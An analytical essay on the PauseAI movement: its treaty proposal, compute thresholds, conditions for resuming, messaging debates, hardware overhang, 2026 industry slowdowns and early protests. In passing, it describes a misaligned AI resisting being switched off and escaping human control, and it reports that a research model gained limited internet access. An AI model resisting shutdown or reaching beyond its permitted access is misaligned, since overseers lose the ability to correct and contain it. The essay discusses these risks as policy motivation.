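# PauseAI's case for pausing frontier AI development

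## What PauseAI is, what it wants paused, and when work could resume

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023.

Its supporters worry about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry comes from the unsolved technical problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned chatbot gives bad answers, but a misaligned system that outdid people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might stop anyone from switching it off, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. People could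 also misuse such a system, for instance to design a biological weapon. Many researchers think all this unlikely, but some people inside AI companies share the worry. Saillofest (2026), in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA*, reported that a leading engineer at the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming years above 10%.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and Meindertsma put his job on hold to campaign for a longer pause. He told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024) that he wanted it to last as long as it takes to make AI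 safe. PauseAI still uses "pause" to mean a global halt of indefinite length that ends when certain conditions are met.

### Two organisations and very little money

PauseAI Global, the international organisation, has been a registered non-profit foundation since February 2024, according to its donation page. It is a federation whose national chapters sign up to a common charter and message, run their own campaigns, and use the name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years building the French chapter unpaid, took over as chief executive in December 2025. Meindertsma now chairs the board, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page.

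PauseAI US is a separate American charity under Holly Elmore, with three employees in mid-2026. There is some friction over how separate it is from PauseAI Global, whose website lists Elmore among its chapter leaders. Yet *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post by da Rui and Fournes from around June 2026, describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. A reader replied under the post that the public will credit and blame both groups for what either does, and that only a new name would change this.

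The same post has the fullest account of the finances. PauseAI Global had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than fifteen countries, and would run out of money in October 2026. Fournes and his co-author estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to run a much larger operation. The shortage was already affecting the chapters. In *one year of pauseai uk*, the British group reported that Global could fund it only until the end of June.

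The movement is still active after October. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the French chapter had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty. The march is weak evidence about Global's finances, because the French chapter has paying members and its own payroll. On 25 November Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots AI safety groups in general "very underfunded" and wrote that they needed money within weeks. It is unclear whether Global raised its $300,000.

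### What would stop, and who would check

PauseAI set out its plan in a short document in October 2024. World leaders would negotiate a treaty at a summit, and every UN member state would sign it. The treaty would create an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

A developer would need this agency's permission before training any model above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The developer would need permission again before release, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities, although PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. Above a second, far higher threshold, no one could train general AI unless its safety could be guaranteed.

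By February 2025, PauseAI had lost patience with summits, noting that three had produced nothing legally binding (PauseAI, 2025, in a version that survives on a mirror site). It called for a new treaty process that would include the United States and China, take less than the usual years, and give no single country a veto. It also wanted buy-in from all countries. These aims are in tension, because a process without vetoes must be able to go ahead without the countries that object, and the document gives no procedure for reconciling them.

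Enforcement would begin with hardware. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips developers use for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. An agency could therefore track chips from the factory onwards. It could also inspect data centres, monitor electricity use and financial transactions, and reward whistleblowers. Any treaty of this kind has to include some response to a government that builds in secret. For states that break the treaty, PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* proposes economic sanctions and accepts that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

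Others have drafted similar treaties. Otto Barten, who sits on PauseAI Global's board, co-wrote *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews several of them. The most detailed comparable proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. MIRI's *Summary* describes a treaty covering any cluster of computers above the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of 2023. The United States and China would initially run the governing council by unanimous agreement.

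PauseAI wants to exempt narrow AI, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, but it never defines "narrow". An earlier draft of PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong* explained that the term was left undefined because developers would have strong incentives to stretch the definition. The exemption therefore depends on size. An image classifier is exempt because it is small, while a video generator large enough to exceed the thresholds would count as general AI whatever its makers called it. This seems the right choice, because PauseAI also worries that a very powerful narrow model might pick up general abilities while learning to do its one job well.

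### Where the lines fall

In the October 2024 text, the ban covers systems "more powerful than GPT-4", defined as models that meet any one of three conditions: more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) of training, or capabilities that their makers should expect to exceed GPT-4's. The second condition is a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the number of operations. The February 2025 text no longer mentions GPT-4. It keeps the first two conditions and replaces the third with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, so the new condition sets a numerical limit at about GPT-4's level.

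A standard rule of thumb shows which models these lines would stop:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The table applies the rule to three models, using an assumed sustained speed of 4×10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100.

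| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware needed | Under PauseAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹³ | 6×10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 chips for about six months | Over the compute threshold, so no training without guaranteed safety |
| 7×10¹⁰ | 1.5×10¹³ | 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 chips for about 18 days | Under the size and compute lines, but needs the agency's approval |
| Just over 10⁹ | 2×10¹⁰ | 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP | One chip for about three and a half days | Some 80,000 times below the compute threshold, but needs the agency's approval |

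The model in the middle row could still fall under the ban if its makers expected it to score above 86% on MMLU. PauseAI admits that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on lower compute thresholds instead. It would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP and set a second threshold at 10²⁴, which the middle model exceeds.

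The bottom row is a bigger problem for PauseAI. Ten thousand chips in one building draw enough power for inspectors to notice, but one chip running for half a week does not, and no plausible chip-tracking system would find it. The approval rule therefore covers much more than inspectors could check. PauseAI offers the billion-parameter figure only as an example, and an agency that wanted enforceable rules would presumably raise it considerably.

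All the upper thresholds mark where the frontier stood in 2023, and leading models passed them long ago. When Meindertsma began, a halt at this level would have frozen the frontier roughly in place. In December 2026 it would forbid the leading companies to train anything as capable as the products they already sell, which is closer to a rollback than a pause. It is also unclear what would happen to those products, because the ban covers new training but the deployment rule, read literally, could apply to models already in use.

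Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed compute threshold allows increasingly capable models, while a fixed exam score rules out smaller and smaller ones. MIRI's draft has a technical body that can revise the thresholds. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 texts have no equivalent, though PauseAI does anticipate a time when someone could train a dangerous system on consumer hardware. For that situation, it suggests limiting progress in chips and the publication of more efficient algorithms, which would be very different from inspecting a few dozen large buildings. In 2024, the organisation modelled the publication limits on the ban on illegal pornography. PauseAI (2026), in a version of 5 April quoted by a third-party catalogue, instead cites restrictions on dangerous biological research, which is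 the better comparison.

### When work could resume

PauseAI has described its conditions for resuming in several ways, and they do not amount to the same thing.

The treaty text would allow training when safety can be "guaranteed", presumably as judged by the agency that approves training runs. If "guaranteed" means certain, no complex machine has ever met that standard. The agency could instead accept a very small, stated chance of failure, as aviation regulators do, but PauseAI names no figure.

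Elsewhere the condition is that AI be "provably safe". Meindertsma explained to Greenberg in 2024 that this means a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as escaping human control or helping to create a biological weapon. Anyone competent can check a proof, but someone must first specify exactly what it has to establish, and Greenberg challenged him on this. A system that can find security holes in software can find them in its user's own code or in a stranger's. The difference is the user's intentions, and it is hard to see how a theorem about the system could settle those. Meindertsma agreed that this was a good point. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, had no idea how to do it, and did not know exactly how to define one. He suggested leaving the standard to a group of mathematicians and safety experts, and thought it might require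 only that a system cannot escape human control.

PauseAI's page on the risks of pausing has a softer test, "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely", in both technical and democratic terms. The earlier draft's test was a "good enough consensus" about aligning AI of any power, so the revision requires more agreement about a smaller claim. Of all the wordings, this is the easiest for real institutions to meet, since scientific fields do reach consensus. It is also the easiest to dispute, because PauseAI does not specify whose agreement counts or what share of experts must agree, and many of the people who know most about frontier systems work for the companies that want to build them.

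Democratic control is a separate condition, because even a perfectly obedient system would fail it if one company or one government controlled the system. In the April 2026 version, PauseAI would let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, including the instructions and values its makers give it. Governments would therefore decide, and because PauseAI considers China's participation crucial, the veto could rest partly with states that are not democracies. PauseAI does not put a number on "sufficiently large" in that passage.

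Greenberg told Meindertsma that a company founder would find all this frustratingly vague. Meindertsma agreed, but argued that vagueness about when to restart is the less serious mistake, because a pause can be reversed and the creation of superhuman AI cannot. This is a good argument if the pause really is reversible, but PauseAI's own documents give some reason to doubt that. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable, and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems".

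Some people who take the risks of AI seriously worry that a ban would never end. PauseAI attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the concern that fear of AI might grow until all development becomes taboo, and humanity would then lose both the benefits and AI's help against other dangers. PauseAI replies that it would state the conditions for resuming in advance, and that it wants to ban only the largest general models. The narrow scope is somewhat reassuring, at least while the thresholds for the ban stay high. Stating the conditions in advance offers little reassurance if the condition is provable safety, which the movement's founder doubts anyone can achieve.

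Many alignment researchers think they need to study powerful systems to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI would let the agency approve certain larger training runs for this research, provided that it can assure their safety. But assuring safety is what the researchers would be trying to learn. The solution would be to proceed in small steps, each slightly beyond what people already understand, and PauseAI has not described such steps. If alignment research stalls, PauseAI's fallback is to enhance human intelligence with other technologies.

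KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, answers the fear of permanence differently. She thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about a technology this valuable. She compares refusing to stop on those grounds to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. This is more persuasive than PauseAI's reply, because it relies on what later generations will want and needs no formula from the present one. But it requires a treaty that later generations can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, allows for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, while PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 texts contain no such clause. MIRI is blunter than PauseAI about how long a halt might last in practice, writing that it "could mean decades".

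### Whether one country should go first

PauseAI wrote in October 2024 that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, especially the United States, or even California alone, because nearly all the leading companies are there. In the next paragraph, it conceded that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long unless the others do too. The 2025 version keeps both passages.

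A national pause and a treaty can be compatible if one country stops for a while and uses the time to bring the others into the treaty. But PauseAI also lists a national pause among the outcomes that might be worse than no pause, since it could let a less careful actor be the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Whether California should act alone then depends on how long its lead would last and how likely a treaty is within that time, and PauseAI doesn't estimate either.

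PauseAI's *Theory of Change* tells supporters not to expect a local pause and proposes two ways to reach a global one. The first is a treaty. The second is a "unilateral supply-chain pause", in which Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stops and the whole industry stops with it. Only one company would act, but no developer would gain on its rivals. PauseAI overstates how quickly this would work, because developers could go on training for years with the chips they already own.

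By mid-2026 the official position had hardened, and da Rui and Fournes write that the organisation wants a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". Some people in the AI safety field still believe that PauseAI wants the more careful companies to stop on their own, and hold it against the movement. They are mistaken, because neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of the proposal asks any developer to stop alone. They have a better case about countries, since earlier texts urged the United States to go first. "Never" fairly describes what PauseAI Global's present leaders want, but it does not bind PauseAI US, which sums up its demand as a pause on frontier development "until it is safe to proceed", with no mention of a treaty.

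## Why the demand is "pause" and not "regulate" or "slow"

PauseAI US deliberately keeps its demand short. Holly Elmore explained why in September 2023, writing for the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the AI safety field grew out of EA. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A public demand has to be short, clear and memorable, because campaigners rarely get a second chance to explain themselves.
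2. "Regulate AI" fails this test. People want to regulate AI for conflicting purposes, and the phrase doesn't tell a politician which of them to serve.
3. "Align AI" is too technical. A listener who gets a subtle point wrong may end up backing a harmful policy, such as building more capable systems in the name of safety.
4. "Pause AI" is hard to misread in a dangerous way. Someone who takes in only those two words still supports more time for safety research.
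5. The word moves the burden of proof. Companies would have to show that a system is safe before building it, whereas today their critics have to show that it is dangerous.
6. A pause would address every kind of AI harm, from lost jobs to extinction, or at least stop the existing harms from growing.
7. A bold demand shifts the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as respectable. Licensing and monitoring then look moderate.

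Elmore expects politicians and journalists to garble any message, so she picked one that still does some good when garbled. She cares less about how a pause comes about. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she described it as an outcome that she was open to reaching in very different ways. One was a law making developers pay everyone whose writing they train on, if that made large language models, the systems behind chatbots, too expensive to build. She would not campaign for such a law because it would obscure the reason for pausing.

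This is also why she welcomes regulation that only delays AI development. American law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain construction projects in advance, but only to write those effects down. Elmore cited an estimate that a federal agency takes 3.4 years on average to finish an assessment. She thought a similar duty on AI developers would be "a godsend", given that some experts feared catastrophe within five years. The comparison is a little generous, since environmental reviews take years partly because opponents can sue over a poor one. Without that threat, an AI review might be a short form that a company completes in a few days.

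### One demand, held loosely

Da Rui and Fournes gave PauseAI Global's version of the argument in mid-2026, writing that a movement "cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one demand it can defend. But they call the pause an instrument, and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. Elmore is more committed to the policy itself, which she considers the best way forward as well as a good slogan. In practice, PauseAI Global would probably struggle to change its demand, because the demand is in its name and its members joined to campaign for it.

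In the comments under their post, one reader passed on a worry from a private group chat that industry would co-opt any mass movement and end up with rules that entrench the big AI companies. The precedent was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator that critics say the railways took over. Fournes replied that a movement with a precise demand is harder to capture. If a company offers an ethics board, supporters of a pause can see at once that it isn't a pause, while supporters of "regulation" might have to argue about it for months.

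Another reader, who thought PauseAI well worth funding, agreed with the goal of a pause but knew "much more palatable ways" to present it to policymakers. Fournes was happy to leave that tailoring to organisations that specialise in policy. The discussion also turned to why the Future of Life Institute had attracted far more support for its own statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Fournes put this down to resources, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024, and added that prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. Money can explain why fewer people hear of PauseAI, but not why people who have heard of it stay away, and some of them may dislike the word "pause".

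### What the polls measure

Elmore relied heavily on polls. In the week after the open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked American adults about a six-month pause on AI research and found 58–61% in favour, depending on the framing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, repeated the poll and found 51% in favour of pausing the development of large-scale AI systems. In a further poll on 21–27 August 2023, 58% supported a six-month pause.

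None of these questions described PauseAI's demand, which is for a global pause with no end date. Elmore's own figures also show more support for a milder wording. In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, released on 11 August 2023, 82% of American adults said that AI development should go slowly and deliberately.

The pattern held in 2025. In a Gallup poll of more than 3,000 American adults that spring, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This result is the closest match to Elmore's point about the burden of proof. However, the institute campaigns on the issue, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent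 ban. The question also concerned superhuman systems, so the result is weak evidence of whether the public would accept a halt at roughly GPT-4's level.

Agreeing with a policy in a survey doesn't show that people rank it above other issues. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 which possible causes of human extinction concerned them, 46% named AI, behind nuclear weapons at 66%, world war at 65%, and climate change and pandemics at 52% each. Only 4% of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought AI the most likely cause. An issue can rank low and still influence politicians. Barely 0.5% of Americans name Medicare or Social Security as their top concern, yet few politicians would dare to cut either. But those programmes have millions of beneficiaries who vote on them. Da Rui and Fournes more or less concede that AI has no comparable group of voters, describing public concern as widespread and "almost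 entirely unorganised", and they want PauseAI to organise it.

### Whether a simple message can stay accurate

Many people in AI safety distrust slogans. Rob Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety to a general audience, made the case against them to Elmore in an autumn 2023 conversation, which jacobjacob published as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had taken a sign reading "Careful Now" to a protest, partly because he could think of little else he fully endorsed that would fit on a sign. He thought a given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, and felt that shouting for it would be almost dishonest.

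Elmore answered that a slogan gives up specificity, not correctness. "Pause AI" leaves out the length and means of the pause, but that doesn't make it false. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can honestly call for a ceasefire without having drafted its terms.

Miles then suggested that people might misread "Pause AI" as covering all AI, including safe and narrow systems that would save lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause development and deployment, "I think", and that she was not very concerned if the public's picture was biased towards danger. This is a weak point in her case, because PauseAI's written proposal exempts narrow AI, yet Elmore, its leading American advocate, did not clearly reject the misreading. On the later podcast she said that narrow AI was not the target, though she wouldn't commit to exempting it.

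Her own experience suggests that any wording can draw criticism. For a protest at Meta's San Francisco office, she chose what she thought was a simple message, that the company should not release its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some people found it too technical, and someone on Twitter took it to mean that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's and implied that she was racist. She concluded that advocates should leave critics as little as possible to misinterpret. "Pause AI" is harder to misinterpret than "don't share your model weights."

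Miles also doubted that a campaign gains by listing every harm. If you make one strong claim, he said, opponents have to answer it or ignore you, but if you make three, they can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore thought this was true of arguments but possibly not of advocacy. Campaigning on many harms has brought PauseAI members, but a director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. As a result, the chapter has to keep steering its public message back to extinction.

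By the end Miles accepted that pausing would be better than not pausing. He was still unsure whether *advocating* a pause would help, since political campaigns often have the opposite of their intended effect. Elmore mentioned a fellow organiser who doubted the policy but was confident in the campaign.

### Overhang

Elmore calls hardware overhang the most serious technical objection to a pause. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while training is paused, and the first big run afterwards would use all the improvements at once. That run might produce a system so much more capable than earlier systems that nothing researchers had learned from them would apply.

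Suppose the computing power available for the largest run grows by a factor *h* each year, and better algorithms multiply its usefulness by *a*. After a pause of *T* years,

jump in effective compute = (*h* × *a*)^*T*

With illustrative values of *h* = 2 and *a* = 3, a two-year pause ends in a 36-fold jump. Elmore replies that both rates would fall. She argued in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, from early 2024, that data centres are by far the main buyers of these chips, that manufacturers wouldn't make them without customers, and that demand from other uses, such as rendering Pixar films, is limited. She told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that engineers would also move to other jobs. If a pause cut the rates to *h* = 1.2 and *a* = 1.5, the jump after two years would be about 3.2-fold.

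Her answer on chips is still fairly good, but her answer on algorithms has aged badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in how people see its technology, but if he is right, much of the research workforce would be AI systems running on chips that the companies already own, and would not leave for other jobs during a pause. A halt to training would therefore have to cover automated research as well, which is much harder to inspect than a large training run.

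Elmore's other remedy is a "moving bright line", a term she credits to Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI trends. Governments would raise the legal limit on training compute by a scheduled amount each year. In the example above, a limit that rose by a factor of 1.2 a year would replace the single 3.2-fold jump with two 1.8-fold steps, and researchers could study each new system before the next. This looks like the best answer to the overhang problem, but it is a slowdown and would be difficult to describe honestly as a pause.

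In a September 2023 debate on the EA movement's online forum, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire, partly because of overhang. She also argued that it would deprive alignment researchers of the stronger models they learn from and push development towards countries and groups that take less care. The loss to research was a better objection then than it is now, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study. The concern about pushing development elsewhere still counts against a national pause, and PauseAI answers it with the proposed international treaty.

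Matthew Barnett, writing in the same debate, feared that a pause could become indefinite and that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to enforce it as the technology became cheaper. Elmore does not treat an indefinite pause as a failure. She told the podcast that humanity might wisely take "maybe even a century", and when the host asked about pandemics and climate change in the meantime, she answered that rushing to build AI in time to solve them would be more dangerous. The disagreement is about how likely AI is to go wrong, since someone who puts the risk at 50% will accept a century of forgone medical advances more readily than someone who puts it at 1%.

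### Waiting for the right moment

Some people favour a pause but want it later. They argue that researchers learn most from the systems closest to superintelligence, so the ideal pause would start just before anyone could build superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander called a version of this a "surgical pause".

Elmore thinks it is hopeless to hold off on a pause until the last safe moment, because nobody knows when that is. She compares it to braking just before a cliff that the driver can't see. A pause that late would also be fragile, because a single violation could produce superintelligence. And campaigners can't time a pause, because they don't know how many years they will need to win support. Her interviewer on The Inside View objected that campaigning in 2019 would have been far less efficient than campaigning after ChatGPT. She replied that trying to be clever about timing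 "could be fatal".

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei restated the timing objection from a company's side. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, an early pause would have achieved less than Elmore hoped. But Elmore was judging when to start asking for a pause, which is a different question from when a pause would be useful. More than three years after she began, there is still no treaty, which rather supports her decision to start early.

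However, her demand for a safety margin has become uncomfortable for her own side. She said on the podcast that a good pause needs such a margin, and that if the dangerous model were very close, other measures such as close monitoring might be better. She concluded that governments should pause as soon as possible, but the longer they take, the more her caveat applies.

### Slowing down in 2026

During 2026, "slow" became respectable inside the industry. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the American government for tools to slow AI if needed. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that major developers backed Amodei's September essay. "Slow" clearly attracts people whom "pause" does not, but it also commits them to less. The staff asked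 only for the ability to slow down, and Amodei specified that pacing does not mean halting training.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November but still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. The concern about authoritarian states applies to a unilateral pause, whereas PauseAI's treaty would also bind China if China signed it.

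He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of this and related measures, and Lifland (2026) published the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

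| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait, set at 60–90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes the longer one for legislation. The estimates for both waits assume that developers keep to them throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and all the numbers depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up its own development. Still, it is easy to see why the first figure is tiny, because research continues during the six weeks and developers make up most of the lost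 time when training starts. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a delay can be very substantial for Anthropic's competitive position and still barely postpone the danger.

OpenAI's stoppages were shorter. In August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that works by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In both cases OpenAI was responding to its own internal problems, and it decided for itself when to resume work.

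None of this meets PauseAI Global's demand for a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes had written in mid-2026 that some company leaders stay in the race because they fear the outcome would be worse without them, and that campaigners should show them a way out through cooperation. Lifland also thinks the risk can't become very small without international coordination, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China kept racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

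These months support Elmore's complaint about vague demands, since "slow" turned out to be compatible with a delay of two or three days. They also show a problem with "pause". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called Anthropic's decision a delay, as Amodei did, but StanislavKrym called it a pause in a headline. "Pause" can mean six weeks at one company or an indefinite global halt, so it is easier to co-opt than Fournes suggests.

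### "Freeze AI Now" and "Stop the AI Race"

PauseAI also competes with another protest group, Irreplaceable, an American non-profit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour leaders. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described the aim as a pause during which the public and Congress could set guardrails. Such a freeze could end when Congress passes a law, whether or not anyone has learned to build safe systems.

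Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* is modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. The walkout's organisers say that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". They eventually did, but neither government adopted the freeze the marchers wanted. The precedent therefore fits Elmore's argument that bold demands make milder agreements possible better than it fits the hope of winning the demand itself.

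The campaign also tests her answer to the fear of politicisation. In 2023 her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI", and that his opponents would turn against the idea overnight. She thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. "Freeze" has drawn its coalition mostly from the left. Irreplaceable lists the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, among its partners, and the two senators it quotes are Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats. It raises extinction alongside jobs, privacy, surveillance and the climate. PauseAI is not among the listed partners, and da Rui and Fournes want language that works across the political mainstream. But if voters come to treat "pause" and "freeze" as the same demand, careful language may not do much to stop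 "pause" from becoming partisan.

Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign, is a partner in the walkout, and one of its organisers spoke outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that day. Its name implies that competition is the problem, which is easy to understand and matches how many people in the companies describe their own situation. But a merger or a government monopoly could end the race and still leave the winner free to keep building. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that she doesn't believe competition is the root of the problem, because a single company would have plenty of reason to rush.

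## The protests at AI companies and what they achieved

PauseAI protests because it thinks politicians need a reason to act on what they already believe. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert briefing a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) about AI. The MEP believes most of it but does nothing, because voters aren't writing to her about AI and acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting. They say they saw this happen at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

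That is one conversation, and asking for more public support can be a polite way of saying no, but the reasoning is plausible. Fournes used to work in finance, where fund managers who lose money keep their clients only if everyone else loses money too. A politician who is the first to publicly express worry about AI takes a similar risk, and a visible movement reduces that risk.

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires five things:

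1. public support so visible that leaders gain by signing a treaty
2. agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

They say that PauseAI mainly supplies the public support, the political will and the readiness for a sudden event, and they leave elite opinion and treaty design to experts and policy organisations. The claim about political will is the weakest, since PauseAI considers China's participation crucial but had no organised presence in Asia when they wrote. They acknowledge that governments agreed earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but they answer that companies and governments have far stronger incentives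 to continue with AI.

Da Rui and Fournes treat a protest as a way to show politicians how many voters care and how much. They draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who argued that leaders judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. By that standard, a very small protest could do harm by suggesting that hardly anyone cares. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI separately argues that small protests are useful because the subject is new enough for the press to cover them and because they attract members. So it makes sense to judge the early protests by their press coverage and recruits, and the later ones by their size as well.

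### The protests of 2023 and 2024

The first protests were tiny. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, said in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and fellow campaigner Alistair Stewart turned up to the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI describes a protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action, but its own dated list puts protests in London and San Francisco a few days earlier.

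| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Two, if this is the protest Miller remembers | A pause |
| 20 May 2023 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI | No figure | A pause |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | PauseAI | No figure | A pause |
| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | Elmore; not an official PauseAI action | No figure | No release of model weights |
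| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities in six countries | PauseAI and partners | No figure | No superintelligence; limits that apply before training starts |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI US | No figure | A pause, and no military work |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | No figure | A pause |

PauseAI's list doesn't include headcounts or replies from the companies. None of the companies paused. Elmore's protest at Meta is almost certainly the San Francisco event of 29 September that PauseAI marks as unofficial, though the list doesn't name Meta.

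The early protests did better at attracting the press. On 24 May 2023 a small group, again not officially PauseAI, protested at University College London, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking. Many news outlets covered the protest. Altman was on a world tour and had met the British prime minister the day before, so journalists were already looking for stories about AI policy.

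PauseAI chose its later dates in the same way. The October protests came eleven days before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and PauseAI protested there too. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, which an executive could do without giving up any advantage. The May 2024 protests, reported in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), took place shortly before a second summit in Seoul. PauseAI organised a larger round for the French summit of February 2025, adding Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The number of countries shows that the movement was spreading, but a protest in a new country may involve only a few people.

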